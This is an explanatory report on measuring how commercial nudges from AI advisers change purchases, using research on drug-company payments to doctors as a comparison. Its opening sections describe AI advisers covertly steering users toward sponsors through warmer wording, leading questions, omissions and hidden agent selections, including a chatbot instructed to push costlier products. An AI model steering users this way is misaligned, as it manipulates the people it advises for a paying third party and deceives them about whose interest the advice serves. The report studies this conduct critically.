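# Measuring how much commercial nudges from AI advisers change what people buy and decide

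## The question, the terms and the comparison with doctors

AI advisers are conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT or an online shop's own assistant, that people ask for recommendations about purchases, money and health. Some of the companies that run them earn money from sellers. A commercial nudge is any feature of an adviser's output that favours a seller's interest while leaving the user free to choose otherwise. Research on how much such nudges change real choices is new, but medical researchers have long studied the closely related question of whether sales visits and free meals from drug companies change what doctors prescribe.

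Suppose a user asks an AI adviser for running shoes. She runs on pavement three times a week, wants to spend about 120 euros and has no favourite brand. The adviser lists four pairs, starting with one whose maker pays the company behind the adviser. It describes that pair slightly more warmly than the other three, and she buys it.

A researcher cannot tell from her purchase alone how much the payment mattered. She might have picked the same shoe from a neutral list, or already been leaning toward it because a friend wears it. The researcher would need to know what the adviser would have written if nobody had paid, and what she would have bought after reading that. It would also help to know whether she noticed the bias, and whether the shoe she bought was worse or more expensive than the one she would otherwise have chosen. The researcher cannot observe both outcomes for the same person,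 and so has to compare groups of many users.

### Forms of commercial nudge

The most familiar form of commercial nudge is a labelled card beside the answer. OpenAI's announcement of its first advertising test showed a user getting tips for a potluck dinner, followed by a sponsored listing for an enchilada kit.

A seller can also get a place in the list of recommendations, ideally at the top. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a format called Highlighted Answers for AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. When someone preparing for a trip asks for the best language apps, an advertiser's app can appear among AI Mode's recommendations, labelled "Sponsored".

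A nudge in the wording is harder to spot. Zac and Gal ran a laboratory experiment in which people shopped on Amazon with real money, some with the help of a chatbot. When one participant wanted a black T-shirt for under 15 euros, the chatbot offered some cheap options and then asked "why not invest just a bit more" in one that would last. A human shop assistant might have said the same thing.

An adviser can also steer through the questions it asks. If it asks the shoe buyer whether she ever runs on trails, and the sponsor is strong in trail shoes, the conversation has turned towards the sponsor before any product is mentioned. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", from the AI search company Perplexity, as one of the few deployed examples. Perplexity has since reportedly phased them out.

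Omission is even harder to detect. Qiu and Mei imagine a user who asks about retirement planning and gets a reply that quietly favours active investment management over index funds. Every sentence in such a reply could be true. Finally, an agent that acts on the user's behalf can narrow the options before the user sees them. If it searches one travel-booking site and not another, the user never learns which hotels were missing.

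The card is an advertisement shown next to the advice. Steering is a nudge made inside the advice, through wording, questions, omissions or an agent's hidden selections. Highlighted Answers fall somewhere between the two, since they are labelled as advertisements but placed within the advice.

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence from AI advisers into four tiers: product mentions, the framing of content, the redirection of behaviour, and the slow shaping of preferences over many conversations. Each tier acts on something harder to observe than the one before. They find that both the deployed systems and the academic proposals for selling such influence cluster in the more easily observed tiers, and they call the evidence on the others fragmentary. They also point out that the influence doesn't require a payment. A platform may favour its own products, and an outside seller may rewrite its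 web pages so that models recommend it more often. A researcher measuring the influence would have to remove the payment in the first case, the platform's preference in the second and the rewritten page in the third, even though the shopper may buy the same product in all three.

### What the makers say

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers of ChatGPT, and has since extended them to dozens of countries. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements "do not influence the answers", are labelled as sponsored and appear separately from the reply. OpenAI chooses an advertisement by matching what advertisers submit against the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*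 (2026) reports that a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidate advertisements, separately from the system that writes the reply. On this account, no information from the advertising process reaches the system that writes the reply.

That claim is about steering, and it doesn't address whether the card below the answer changes what people buy, which is presumably what advertisers hope to pay for. In March OpenAI reported that the pilot had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the advertisements, but neither result measures purchases. In February OpenAI's rules kept advertisements away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, but by August they allowed some health and finance advertisements. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since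 March.

Google puts advertising further into the answer itself. Besides Highlighted Answers, it announced advertisements in which its Gemini model writes an explanation of the product alongside the advertiser's own material. Google calls this explainer "independent", but the same announcement offers advertisers a shopping format in which Gemini writes a custom text on why their product may be the right choice, so it is unclear what "independent" means here. Users have to rely mainly on the "Sponsored" label to tell that the text is advertising. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that, since October, advertisements in the American version of AI Mode can also appear when the user asks a follow-up question.

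The Gemini app is a separate product, and Google's position on advertising there has shifted within a year. In December 2025, its head of advertising said there were no current plans for advertisements in the app. By April 2026, its chief business officer was open to the idea. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) then described a vacancy at Google DeepMind for a director of engineering to build the app's advertisements. According to the listing, users should be able to clearly distinguish paid content.

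Qiu and Mei collected the official positions of Microsoft and Anthropic as of May 2026. Microsoft puts advertisements below the reply in its Copilot assistant, uses the whole conversation to trigger them, and introduces them with what it calls an "ad voice", a passage explaining how the advertisement connects with the conversation. Anthropic rules out sponsored links next to conversations with its assistant Claude, advertiser influence on the replies, and product placements that the user did not ask for. Qiu and Mei knew of no production system with a publicly documented auction for placing sponsored content inside generated prose.

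### Ten shoppers

Qiu and Mei give commercial influence a causal definition that fits the shoe buyer well:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u the user's preferences and c the situation, including the conversation so far. The symbol π stands for the commercial intervention and ∅ for its absence. The word "do" means that somebody sets the condition, as an experimenter would, rather than observing who happened to meet it. The formula gives the chance that this user, in this situation, ends up with the product when the nudge is on, minus the chance when it is off.

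The counterfactual is what people would have chosen without the nudge. The incremental effect, which advertisers call lift, is the difference between that and what they actually chose. In the table below, ten imaginary shoppers ask about running shoes, and five of them see a nudge towards a sponsored product, meaning one that a seller pays the adviser's operator to favour.

| Shopper | Saw the nudge? | Would have bought without it | Bought |
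|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Sponsored shoe | Sponsored shoe |
| 3 | Yes | Rival shoe | Sponsored shoe |
| 4 | Yes | Nothing | Sponsored shoe |
| 5 | Yes | Rival shoe | Rival shoe |
| 6 | No | Sponsored shoe | Sponsored shoe |
| 7, 8 and 9 | No | Rival shoe | Rival shoe |
| 10 | No | Nothing | Nothing |

Four of the five nudged shoppers bought the sponsored shoe. Shoppers 1 and 2 would have bought it anyway, so the incremental effect is two sales. The nudge raised the share of the group who bought the shoe from 40% to 80%, a difference of 40 percentage points (pp). We can calculate this because the table's third column shows what each shopper would have bought without the nudge. Real data don't include that information for anyone who saw the nudge.

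An advertiser could easily credit the nudge with all four sales. Attribution means crediting a sale to the last recorded contact before it, whether or not that contact caused it. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced an option to pay per click and tools that let advertisers see what people do after engaging with an advertisement, such as making a purchase. OpenAI argues that a click can be a meaningful signal that the advertisement was relevant and helped someone move forward. That may be true, but shoppers 1 and 2 would click too, quite possibly faster than the others. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) added more measurement tools and attribution partnerships. Counting purchases after clicks helps a business check that its campaign is running, but it doesn't show what shoppers would have bought without the nudge.

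Comparing the nudged shoppers with the rest would overstate the nudge's effect. One of the five who saw no nudge bought the sponsored shoe, or 20%, compared with 80% of the nudged five. The difference is 60 percentage points, but the true effect is 40. The extra 20 points come from targeting, which means showing advertisements to people already likely to choose the product. Two of the nudged five wanted the shoe from the start, compared with one of the other five. Advertising systems are designed to produce this imbalance. OpenAI matches advertisements to what the user is discussing, and the vacancy that Horne described calls for models that combine clues from several messages to detect when someone may be looking to buy. The better such a system gets at finding ready buyers, the more a simple comparison exaggerates its effect on them. If chance decided who saw the nudge, and the groups were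 large, ready buyers would make up about the same share of each group.

Shoppers 3 and 4 both count as incremental sales, and the sponsor is equally happy with either. Shopper 3 switched from a rival, which is diversion, while shopper 4 would otherwise have kept the money, which is expansion. Any harm to shopper 3 depends on how the two shoes compare, but for shopper 4 it depends on whether the purchase was worth making at all. The same distinction matters for drugs, where a promoted pill may replace a similar one or go to a patient who would otherwise have taken none.

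The phrase "without the nudge" could mean the same adviser with the nudge removed, or no adviser at all. In the experiment by Zac and Gal, one group used a version of ChatGPT instructed to push more expensive products, but people who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini, with no sponsor and no such instructions, also spent more than people who used standard online search. Zac and Gal attribute part of this to the chatbots' tendency to recommend established brands, whereas shop search engines favour best sellers. A study that compared a sponsored adviser with a search engine would therefore attribute to sponsorship an effect that the adviser has even without a sponsor.

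A neutral baseline takes some work to define, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions and has leanings that no seller paid for. Qiu and Mei list this definition among the open problems. In practice, the closest approximation is a large set of replies from the same model, with the sponsor's instruction removed and everything else unchanged.

### The persuasion rate

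Percentage points are an imperfect way to compare products, because a nudge cannot win over people who were already going to buy, and a popular product has more of them. Economists therefore often use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who choose the product because of the nudge, out of those who would not have chosen it otherwise. Among the ten shoppers, three of the five who were nudged would not otherwise have chosen the product, and the nudge persuaded two of them, a rate of 67%.

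For two groups that differ in how many people saw the nudge, the formula is

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

where y is the share of a group that chose the product and e the share that saw the nudge. T marks the group that was meant to see it (the treatment group), C marks the control group, and y0 is the share who would choose the product if nobody saw the nudge.

Suppose a company splits 20,000 users at random into two equal groups and switches the nudge on for one. Only 60% of that group read far enough to see it. In the other group, 10% see it anyway, for example because they share a household account. In the first group, 26% choose the sponsored shoe, compared with 21% in the second.

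The groups differ by 5 pp in choices and by 50 pp in exposure. Dividing 0.05 by 0.50 gives 0.10, so seeing the nudge raised the chance of choosing the shoe by 10 pp. A tenth of the control group also saw the nudge, which raised the share choosing the shoe by a tenth of 10 pp, or 1 pp. Without any exposure, that share, y0, would have been 20% instead of 21%. That leaves 80% open to persuasion. Dividing 0.10 by 0.80 gives a persuasion rate of 12.5%, so seeing the nudge persuaded one in eight of the people who would not otherwise have chosen the shoe.

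If 80% of users had wanted the shoe to begin with, the same 10 pp increase would have meant a persuasion rate of 50%. The rate counts only users who didn't already want the product, which makes it useful for comparing products but can also make a modest shift in a popular product look like mass conversion. It is best read alongside the difference in percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that exposure to the nudge puts nobody off. If some users notice the sponsor's influence and reject the sponsored option because of it, the formula subtracts them from the users the nudge persuaded. A rate near zero could therefore hide two sizeable groups whose choices changed in opposite directions.

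A third figure, the sponsored-choice rate, is the share of people who pick a sponsored product. It is easy to confuse with the other two. In the example, it is 30% among those who saw the nudge, but 20 of those 30 percentage points would have been there without the nudge.

### Two ways to read the medical comparison

Drug companies send representatives to doctors to promote particular drugs, a practice known as detailing, and the representatives often bring a meal. In this literature, a payment is any transfer of value from a drug company to a doctor, and most payments are meals. Much as in the shoe case, a seller with an interest in the decision tries to influence it, but the doctor remains free to prescribe something else and might have prescribed the same drug anyway.

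On one reading of the comparison with doctors, called the persuasion reading here, the AI adviser corresponds to the sales representative and the user to the doctor. The representative and the adviser both persuade through selected facts, a friendly manner and good timing. The effect to measure is how much a representative's visit changes the doctor's choices.

On the other reading, which this report calls the reward reading, the adviser corresponds to the doctor. The drug company rewards the doctor as a sponsor rewards the adviser's maker, and the patient, like the shoe buyer, relies on advice from someone with a stake in it. The patient may not know about the lunch, just as a user may not know that the adviser was told to favour one brand.

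The persuasion reading involves one effect, that of the pitch on the choice, while the reward reading involves two, that of the payment on the advice and that of the advice on the choice, which multiply. If a sponsor's money raises the share of replies that recommend its shoe by 20 pp, and half of the users who get that recommendation buy the shoe when they otherwise would not have, the share of users who buy it rises by 10 pp. In medicine, advice almost fully determines the choice, because a patient can seldom obtain a prescription drug that the doctor did not prescribe, whereas a shoe buyer can ignore the advice and look elsewhere. Estimates from prescribing would therefore overstate the effect on shoppers even if AI advisers responded to payment exactly as doctors do. OpenAI's statement that advertisements do not influence answers amounts to a claim that payment has no effect on the advice.

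The comparison may fail outright in some places. An AI adviser receives no meals and owes no favours, so if meals influence doctors mostly through gratitude, that part of the medical evidence has no counterpart in a language model. The company that makes the model does have a financial interest, and it is growing. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annualised one billion dollars less than 200 days after launch. A company can respond to such revenue without any sense of obligation, by deciding what its product does. The medical studies cannot show whether the resulting influence is stronger or weaker than that of a doctor's gratitude.

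An adviser can also adapt its wording to each user. Sales representatives tailor their pitch too, but they visit one doctor at a time and have limited information about each. An adviser has the user's own account of what she wants, written minutes earlier. An experiment on an adviser therefore tests a rule for producing messages, rather than a fixed message like a printed advertisement. The average effect may hide the fact that the rule influences some users a lot and many others hardly at all. The operator can also replace the model next month, and the estimate then describes a system that nobody uses any more.

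An effect too small for a laboratory study to detect could still matter commercially if it reached enough people. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them asked for shopping advice in a given week, and a nudge changed what 0.5% of those people bought, that would make 60,000 changed purchases. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

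One policy for everybody also removes the comparison that much medical research relies on. Some doctors accept meals from drug companies and others do not, often in the same town and the same month, so researchers can compare their prescriptions. When a company changes an adviser for all its users at once, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The company can keep one fairly cheaply by withholding the change from a randomly chosen group of users, known as a holdout. Researchers who study payments to doctors have mostly had to rely on variation they did not control, and drug companies had good reason to buy lunches for doctors who already liked the drug.

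## Payments and prescribing: what observational studies found

Medical researchers can study drug companies' payments to doctors, including free lunches, on a large scale because the US government publishes a record of them. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors. The database, Open Payments, starts in August 2013. For each payment it lists the doctor, the drug or drugs discussed, the value and a rough description, such as a meal or travel. Researchers link these entries to claims from Medicare Part D, the subsidised insurance that covers prescription drugs for about 37 million elderly and disabled Americans. They can then compare what each doctor received with how much of each drug that doctor's patients collected from the pharmacy.

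In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020) counted nearly four million payments to doctors related to 574 drugs between 2013 and 2015. The payments were worth almost a billion dollars in total. More than 95% of them were for food, and the average meal was worth $16. A small number of large payments, for things like consulting and travel, made up most of the money. About 29% of the doctors in Part D received at least one payment.

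The payment record omits free drug samples and sales visits without food. Every estimate from these data also combines the effect of the lunch with the effect of the conversation over it. In the comparison with AI advisers, the lunch is what matters on the reward reading, and the conversation is what matters on the persuasion reading.

### Doctors who got a meal and doctors who did not

The simplest design, the cross-sectional study, compares different doctors over the same period. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) used this design to study four heavily prescribed brand-name drugs. It covered 279,669 doctors and 63,524 payments connected with those drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, with an average value below $20. For each drug, the study compared doctors who had received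 a single meal promoting it with doctors who had received none, after adjusting for specialty, prescribing volume, practice setting and demographic characteristics.

The results are odds ratios. If 10 in every 100 statin prescriptions are for one brand, the odds of that brand are 10 to 90, and an odds ratio of 2 would mean odds of 20 to 90. The ratios looked large for the effect of a meal, but the drugs had small market shares to begin with. The last column below is a rough conversion that treats a drug's average share as its share among doctors who had no meal.

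| Drug | Used for | Odds ratio, one meal against none | Average share of its class | Share implied after one meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Cholesterol | 1.18 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | Blood pressure | 1.70 | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | Blood pressure | 1.52 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 2.18 | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Desvenlafaxine has the highest odds ratio, 2.18, but the smallest gain, 0.7 percentage points. For this drug, the odds ratio does correspond roughly to more than twice as many prescriptions, but the baseline rate was very low.

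DeJong and colleagues called their result an association, and the dates show one reason why. The payments run from August to December 2013, but the prescriptions cover the whole year. A doctor whose first recorded lunch was in November had already written most of that year's prescriptions, and the comparison counts those too. The lunch can't have caused those earlier prescriptions, which may well have been the reason the doctor was offered it.

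Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, used the same year's data and had the same problem with dates. They asked more broadly whether doctors who receive more money from industry cost Medicare more per patient. They sorted the paid doctors in each of 12 specialties into fifths by the amount received. Doctors in the top fifth prescribed drugs that cost more per patient than those prescribed by unpaid doctors in the same specialty, with differences ranging from $27 in general surgery to $2,931 in neurology.

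The neurology figure is hard to attribute to hospitality. Neurologists differ a great deal in what they treat, and only some conditions have very expensive drugs. A neurologist who specialises in one of these conditions will have high costs per patient and many visits from the companies that make the drugs. Perlis and Perlis raised this possibility and noted that they had little information about differences between practices.

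Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues (2021), in *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, compared payments to doctors in 2016 with prescriptions in 2017, so that the payments came first. They matched each paid doctor as closely as they could with an unpaid one by sex, specialty, experience and type of medical school. The paid doctors averaged 134.5 claims for long-acting insulin and the unpaid ones 76.8, a difference of 57.8 claims, or 75%.

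The matching did not account for how many diabetes patients each doctor had. Two family doctors of the same age from similar schools can have very different numbers, and a representative selling insulin will visit the one with more. When Inoue and colleagues also adjusted for each doctor's 2016 claims for diabetes drugs of any kind, the gap between paid and unpaid doctors fell from 57.8 claims to 3.9. This analysis used the full sample of 145,587 doctors instead of the matched pairs, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the difference in samples can hardly explain a fall of more than 90%. They also compared the change in each group's prescribing between 2016 and 2017. Paid doctors gained 2.4 more claims than unpaid ones, about 3% of what an unpaid doctor prescribed.

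The smaller figures may understate the effect of payments. If insulin makers had been buying a doctor lunch since 2012, those lunches had already produced some of the doctor's 2016 claims, and adjusting for 2016 claims removes that influence along with the differences in patients. The 57.8 almost certainly reflects a great deal of targeting. The 3.9 and the 2.4 reflect less, but they measure only what later payments added to a prescribing habit that earlier payments may have helped form.

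### More meals, more prescriptions

Many of these studies also report a dose-response pattern, in which doctors who receive more payments prescribe more. Inoue and colleagues found about 24% more insulin claims for every five additional meals, before adjusting for the number of diabetics. Perlis and Perlis found that costs per patient rose with payments in all 12 specialties.

Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, reviewed ten American studies of painkillers, mostly opioids. In eight, industry payments were associated with more prescribing. In one of the ten, Zezza and Bachhuber grouped paid doctors by how much they had received. Those who got less than $45 supplied 649 more daily doses of opioids a year than matched unpaid doctors, and those who got over $327 supplied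 7,789 more. Hollander and colleagues found that primary care doctors who had received gifts worth $1 to $19 had about 1.6 times the odds of being in a higher quarter of opioid prescribers, compared with doctors who had received none. For gifts of $100 or more, the odds ratio was 3.4 in primary care and 12.59 in psychiatry and neurology.

In a drug trial, a pattern like this is good evidence of cause. The experimenter decides who gets 10 milligrams and who gets 50 without regard to how the patients are doing, so if the second group improves more, the drug is the likely reason. Drug companies, however, look at sales figures before deciding how many lunches to buy a doctor. Carey and colleagues noted that companies commonly monitor individual doctors' prescribing and choose those with high volumes.

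Lunches can correlate with prescriptions even if they have no effect, because sales representatives can buy more of them for doctors who already prescribe more. For example, a representative with a budget for 12 lunches might see that three doctors wrote 20, 60 and 120 insulin prescriptions last year, and buy them one, three and eight lunches respectively. If all three prescribe exactly the same amount the next year, a researcher will still find that doctors who received more lunches wrote more prescriptions, and adding more doctors will only make the association look more certain. The very high odds ratio in psychiatry and neurology could have arisen this way. Most psychiatrists seldom prescribe opioids, so the few who treat chronic pain prescribe far more of them than their colleagues do, and presumably get far more visits from opioid makers.

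So when the seller controls the dose, a dose-response pattern fits both explanations equally well. Gharbia and colleagues treated such a pattern as a possible reason to raise their confidence in the evidence, which they rated as moderate for the amount prescribed. That rating seems generous. The agreement among the ten studies is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they use the same Medicare records for overlapping years and so include many of the same doctors several times. A dose-response pattern would be at least as hard to interpret for an AI adviser. A user who spends three evenings asking about running shoes will see more shoe advertisements than one who asks once, and will also buy more shoes.

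### The same doctor before and after

An event study can help account for some doctors having busier diabetes practices than others, because it compares each doctor's behaviour just before and just after an exposure. Doctors without the exposure serve as controls.

Suppose Dr A has 40 patients on a drug in March and Dr B has 10. A representative buys Dr A lunch in April. By June Dr A has 42 patients on the drug, and Dr B, who got no lunch, has 11. A cross-sectional comparison in June shows a gap of 31 patients. An event study subtracts each doctor's March count, which leaves a gain of two patients for Dr A and one for Dr B. The estimated effect of the lunch is the difference between those gains, or one patient.

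Carey and colleagues studied every Part D drug that companies promoted. Using a random 20% of Part D patients, they counted how many of each doctor's patients were on each drug each month, and marked the month of the doctor's first payment for that drug. Their statistical model gives each combination of doctor and drug its own baseline, called a fixed effect, which accounts for anything about the combination that stays constant, such as a cardiologist's large practice or her liking for one brand. A second set of fixed effects, one for each drug in each month, accounts for changes that affect all doctors, such as a television campaign. They left out combinations with a payment before August 2014 to ensure a full year of data before the first payment.

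Companies targeted their payments at doctors who already prescribed more. Before receiving a payment, these doctors were prescribing about 9% more, measured by spending, than doctors who never received one. In a cross-sectional study, that difference would have looked like an effect of the payment.

The main check on the method is to compare paid and unpaid doctors' prescribing in the year before the payment. If representatives had picked doctors whose use of the drug was already climbing, the paid doctors' prescribing would have been rising faster during that year. Carey and colleagues found that both groups followed the same trend until the month of the payment, when paid doctors' prescribing began to rise relative to that of unpaid doctors. Over the first six months, the paid doctors had 2.2% more patients on the drug, prescribed 1.6% more days' supply and generated 5.2% more spending.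 Spending rose more than the number of patients because expensive drugs accounted for most of the effect.

The absolute increase was tiny, at 0.029 extra patients per doctor per month in a 20% sample of Part D patients, or about 0.15 among all Part D patients. This means that for every seven doctors paid, about one more Part D patient was on the drug in a typical month. The number of patients stayed higher for about nine months, then gradually returned to its earlier level.

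Small payments had about as much effect as large ones. For payments of up to $20, Carey and colleagues found that spending rose by $11 a month in the first six months, compared with $12 for payments of all sizes. A cap on the value of gifts would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

An effect of 2% can still be profitable. Carey and colleagues put the cost of a visit, including lunch, at $213, and found that a doctor who received one payment for a drug received an average of 2.8 over twelve months, counting the first, for a total cost of $596 per doctor. They estimated the extra revenue at $3,051, a return of about 412%. They called this calculation speculative, and it relies on figures from other sources for the cost of a visit and the rebates that companies give insurers. Still, it explains why a company would keep buying lunches even though their effect on prescribing may be hard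 to detect.

The 2.8 payments also affect what the estimate means. It isn't the effect of one lunch, because it includes whatever the later lunches did.

Other researchers have made similar within-doctor comparisons for single drugs or small groups of drugs, and mostly found larger effects. According to Carey and colleagues' summary of this work, Agha and Zeltzer found that small payments raised prescribing of blood thinners by about 10% and large ones by 65%. Shapiro's estimates for sales visits promoting Seroquel, an antipsychotic, imply a rise of about 14% over the following year. Beilfuss and Linde estimated that promotion of patented opioids raised prescriptions for them by 13.3%.

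Beilfuss and Linde found that each contact with a company promoting a patented opioid was associated with 0.71 more claims for patented opioids and 5.3 more for generic ones. Gharbia and colleagues read this as a spillover, and a visit about one painkiller might make a doctor readier to prescribe painkillers in general. But it would be strange for a campaign to increase claims for unpatented rivals seven times as much as claims for the promoted product. The same figures would appear if some doctors' pain practices were growing, since those doctors would attract more visits and also write more opioid prescriptions of every kind.

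Agha and Zeltzer also found that about a quarter of the total effect came from unpaid doctors who were professionally connected to a paid one. This is a problem for every study in this section, because they usually use unpaid colleagues as the control. If Dr A tells Dr B about the new blood thinner and both start to prescribe it, subtracting Dr B's gain from Dr A's understates the influence. Sales visits without a meal cause the same error, because Open Payments doesn't record them and Dr B may have had one.

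The event study could also overstate the effect of payments. A fixed effect removes what is constant about a doctor, and the parallel trends are evidence against a slow build-up, but neither rules out another cause that arrives in the same month as the lunch. For example, a doctor may hear about a trial at a conference, decide to use the drug and then agree to see the representative. Her prescriptions would jump just after the payment even though the payment didn't cause the jump. This seems unlikely to explain the whole jump across 574 drugs, but nobody can tell from these data how much of it this explains.

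Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, applied the same design to cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves, such as infusions. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4.1% over the year after the first payment, starting sharply in the month of the payment and fading after about ten months. The effect was about the same size as in Part D, although there were two reasons to expect a larger one. Medicare pays these doctors a percentage of the drug's price, so an expensive drug earns them more, and it doesn't use the restrictions that hold down costly prescriptions in Part D.

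This figure is closer than the earlier one to the effect of a single lunch, because fewer than one in ten of these doctors received another payment for the same drug within a year. But it is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from under 1% to about 7.5%. Carey and colleagues also required a year without payments first, which excluded the cancer doctors whom companies court most often, so their estimate describes the effect of occasional contact.

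### Doctors who practise near strict hospitals

If a cardiologist has had lunch with the same company every few months for ten years, any lasting influence is part of her baseline, and an event study with fixed effects subtracts it. To measure the effect of the whole relationship, researchers have to compare doctors who have one with doctors who don't, which brings back the problem of targeting. To avoid that problem, they need something that gives some doctors fewer lunches for reasons unrelated to their prescribing preferences.

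*No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) identifies the rules of other doctors' employers as a possible source of variation in the meals doctors receive from drug companies. Many academic medical centres, the hospitals attached to medical schools, restrict gifts and visits from drug companies, and the American Medical Student Association grades how strict each centre is. A company decides how many representatives to send to a region partly by how many doctors they can see there, so the region gets fewer if its biggest hospital bars them. Cardiologists elsewhere in the region then receive fewer lunches, although the hospital's rules don't apply to them.

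The strictness of nearby hospitals is what economists call an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes the exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 60% of cardiologists near lenient hospitals get meals from a company, and its drug makes up 3.1% of their prescriptions. Near strict hospitals, 50% get meals and the share is 3.0%. The gap is 10 percentage points in meals and 0.1 points in prescribing. Dividing 0.1 by 0.10 gives an effect of 1 percentage point for a doctor who gets meals. The persuasion rate calculation used the same division to work out the effect of seeing a nudge when a company's rollout was only partly successful.

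Such estimates are fragile because they divide by a small number, which magnifies any error in the numerator. In the example, if cardiologists near strict hospitals had a slightly stronger preference for generics anyway, and this accounted for 0.05 of the 0.1 points, the true effect would be half the estimate.

Grennan and colleagues studied about 12,250 cardiologists in 2011 and 2012, using payment records that the companies had released before Open Payments began. The drugs were two branded statins, Pfizer's Lipitor and AstraZeneca's Crestor. A one-standard-deviation increase in the strictness of nearby hospitals lowered a cardiologist's chance of getting a meal by about 7 percentage points. The effect was weaker further from the hospitals, as expected if representatives' travel is the cause. To check their results, the researchers had an algorithm choose control variables from 129 that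 described the doctors, their patients, their hospitals and their regions. The results held up across many choices of controls, provided that some regional ones were included, since strict and lenient regions differ in ways that matter for prescribing.

One study estimated that a relationship with a drug company that involves meals raises the average cardiologist's prescribing of the promoted statin by 34%. Cutting the patient's price by $28 a month would have about the same effect, and in 2011 patients paid only about $34 a month for Crestor.

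The effect of meals varied widely between doctors. It was 54% among the cardiologists who received meals from the companies. Among those who did not, the estimated effect was 8%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and there was no detectable effect for the least responsive tenth of doctors. The companies seem to have known which doctors would respond to meals. Grennan and colleagues calculated that meals earned a company $2,417 in extra profit from the median doctor who received them, but would have lost it $1,207 on the median doctor who did not.

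The way drug companies choose which doctors to pay can make payments look less effective than they are, the reverse of the usual bias. In the raw data, the promoted statins had a slightly smaller share among cardiologists who got meals from the drugs' makers (3.3%) than among those who didn't (3.6%), which would suggest that meals reduce prescribing. Grennan and colleagues' explanation is that companies targeted doctors who prescribed little of the drug but would respond to attention, and that the meals raised their prescribing to roughly the level of the other doctors. An ordinary regression with controls found an effect only about half as large as the instrumental-variable method did.

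The direction of the error depends on whom the seller targets. Insulin makers visited doctors with many diabetic patients, which made the influence of payments on the number of claims look much too large. Statin makers visited doctors who were easier to persuade, so the influence of payments looked too small. As in the example of the ten shoppers, advertisements shown to people who were already ready to buy will look more effective than they are. If an operator trains its system to find undecided users, comparing those who saw the advertisement with those who did not will understate the advertisement's effect. An outsider would need to know which users the system was built to find before they could tell the direction of the error.

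The 34% estimate should be read with caution because it is less than half what the same team reported in an earlier draft. *Physician-Industry Interactions* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2018) reported that the average payment raised prescribing by 73%, enough to move a drug's share of cardiovascular prescriptions from 2.7% to about 4.6%. Both versions covered the same drugs and years and used the same basic idea for the instrument. The earlier version estimated a single effect for all doctors, while the later one lets the effect vary from doctor to doctor. In the later version, the team warns that standard instrumental-variable methods can be badly wrong when companies select doctors by how they will respond. The improved method may explain some of the fall in the estimate.

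The later estimate is also imprecise. On the model's scale, the average effect is 0.221, with a standard error of 0.094. Those figures are compatible with an effect of a few per cent or one nearly twice as large as the headline estimate.

### When hospitals shut the door

A third approach is to study what happens when hospitals restrict sales visits to their doctors. Larkin and colleagues (2017) examined 19 academic medical centres that began limiting or banning these visits between 2006 and 2011, and found that prescribing of promoted drugs fell when the policies changed. Grennan and colleagues describe the effect as modest but statistically significant.

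Eisenberg and colleagues (2020), whose study Gharbia and colleagues included in their review, followed opioid prescribing by 47,190 doctors and other prescribers at 85 academic centres from 2013 to 2016. They distinguished four kinds of rule: limits on gifts and meals, limits on paid speaking and consulting, limits on representatives' access, and a duty to disclose ties to industry. Opioid volume fell by 3.0% at centres with at least three of the four and by 8.8% at centres with all four. The larger drop is about 116 days' supply per prescriber per year, from an average of 1,323.

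Rules about gifts and meals had no consistent effect by themselves. Banning representatives was associated with a fall of 4.7%, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence for persuasion over reward as the explanation, since a rule against meals removes the gift but leaves the sales talk in place.

A ban is useful as an experiment because it applies to every doctor in the building, so the company's choice of whom to visit no longer matters there. However, hospitals choose whether and when to adopt a ban. A medical centre that tightened its rules on opioid makers in 2014 may well have tightened its rules on prescribing opioids in the same year. Eisenberg and colleagues also had no information on how well the centres enforced their policies.

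Grennan and colleagues used their statin model to simulate a nationwide ban on meals. Prescriptions for Lipitor and Crestor would fall by 19%. This is smaller than the effect on the average doctor because many cardiologists ate with both companies, whose efforts partly cancelled each other out. Total statin use would fall by only 5%. About 42% of the additional branded prescriptions had replaced generic statins (diversion), and the rest had gone to patients who would otherwise have taken no statin (expansion). These figures don't show whether those patients were better off.

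### Why the estimates differ

The table sets out the main estimates. They all bear on whether drug companies' attention to doctors changes prescriptions.

| Source | Design | Drugs | Estimate |
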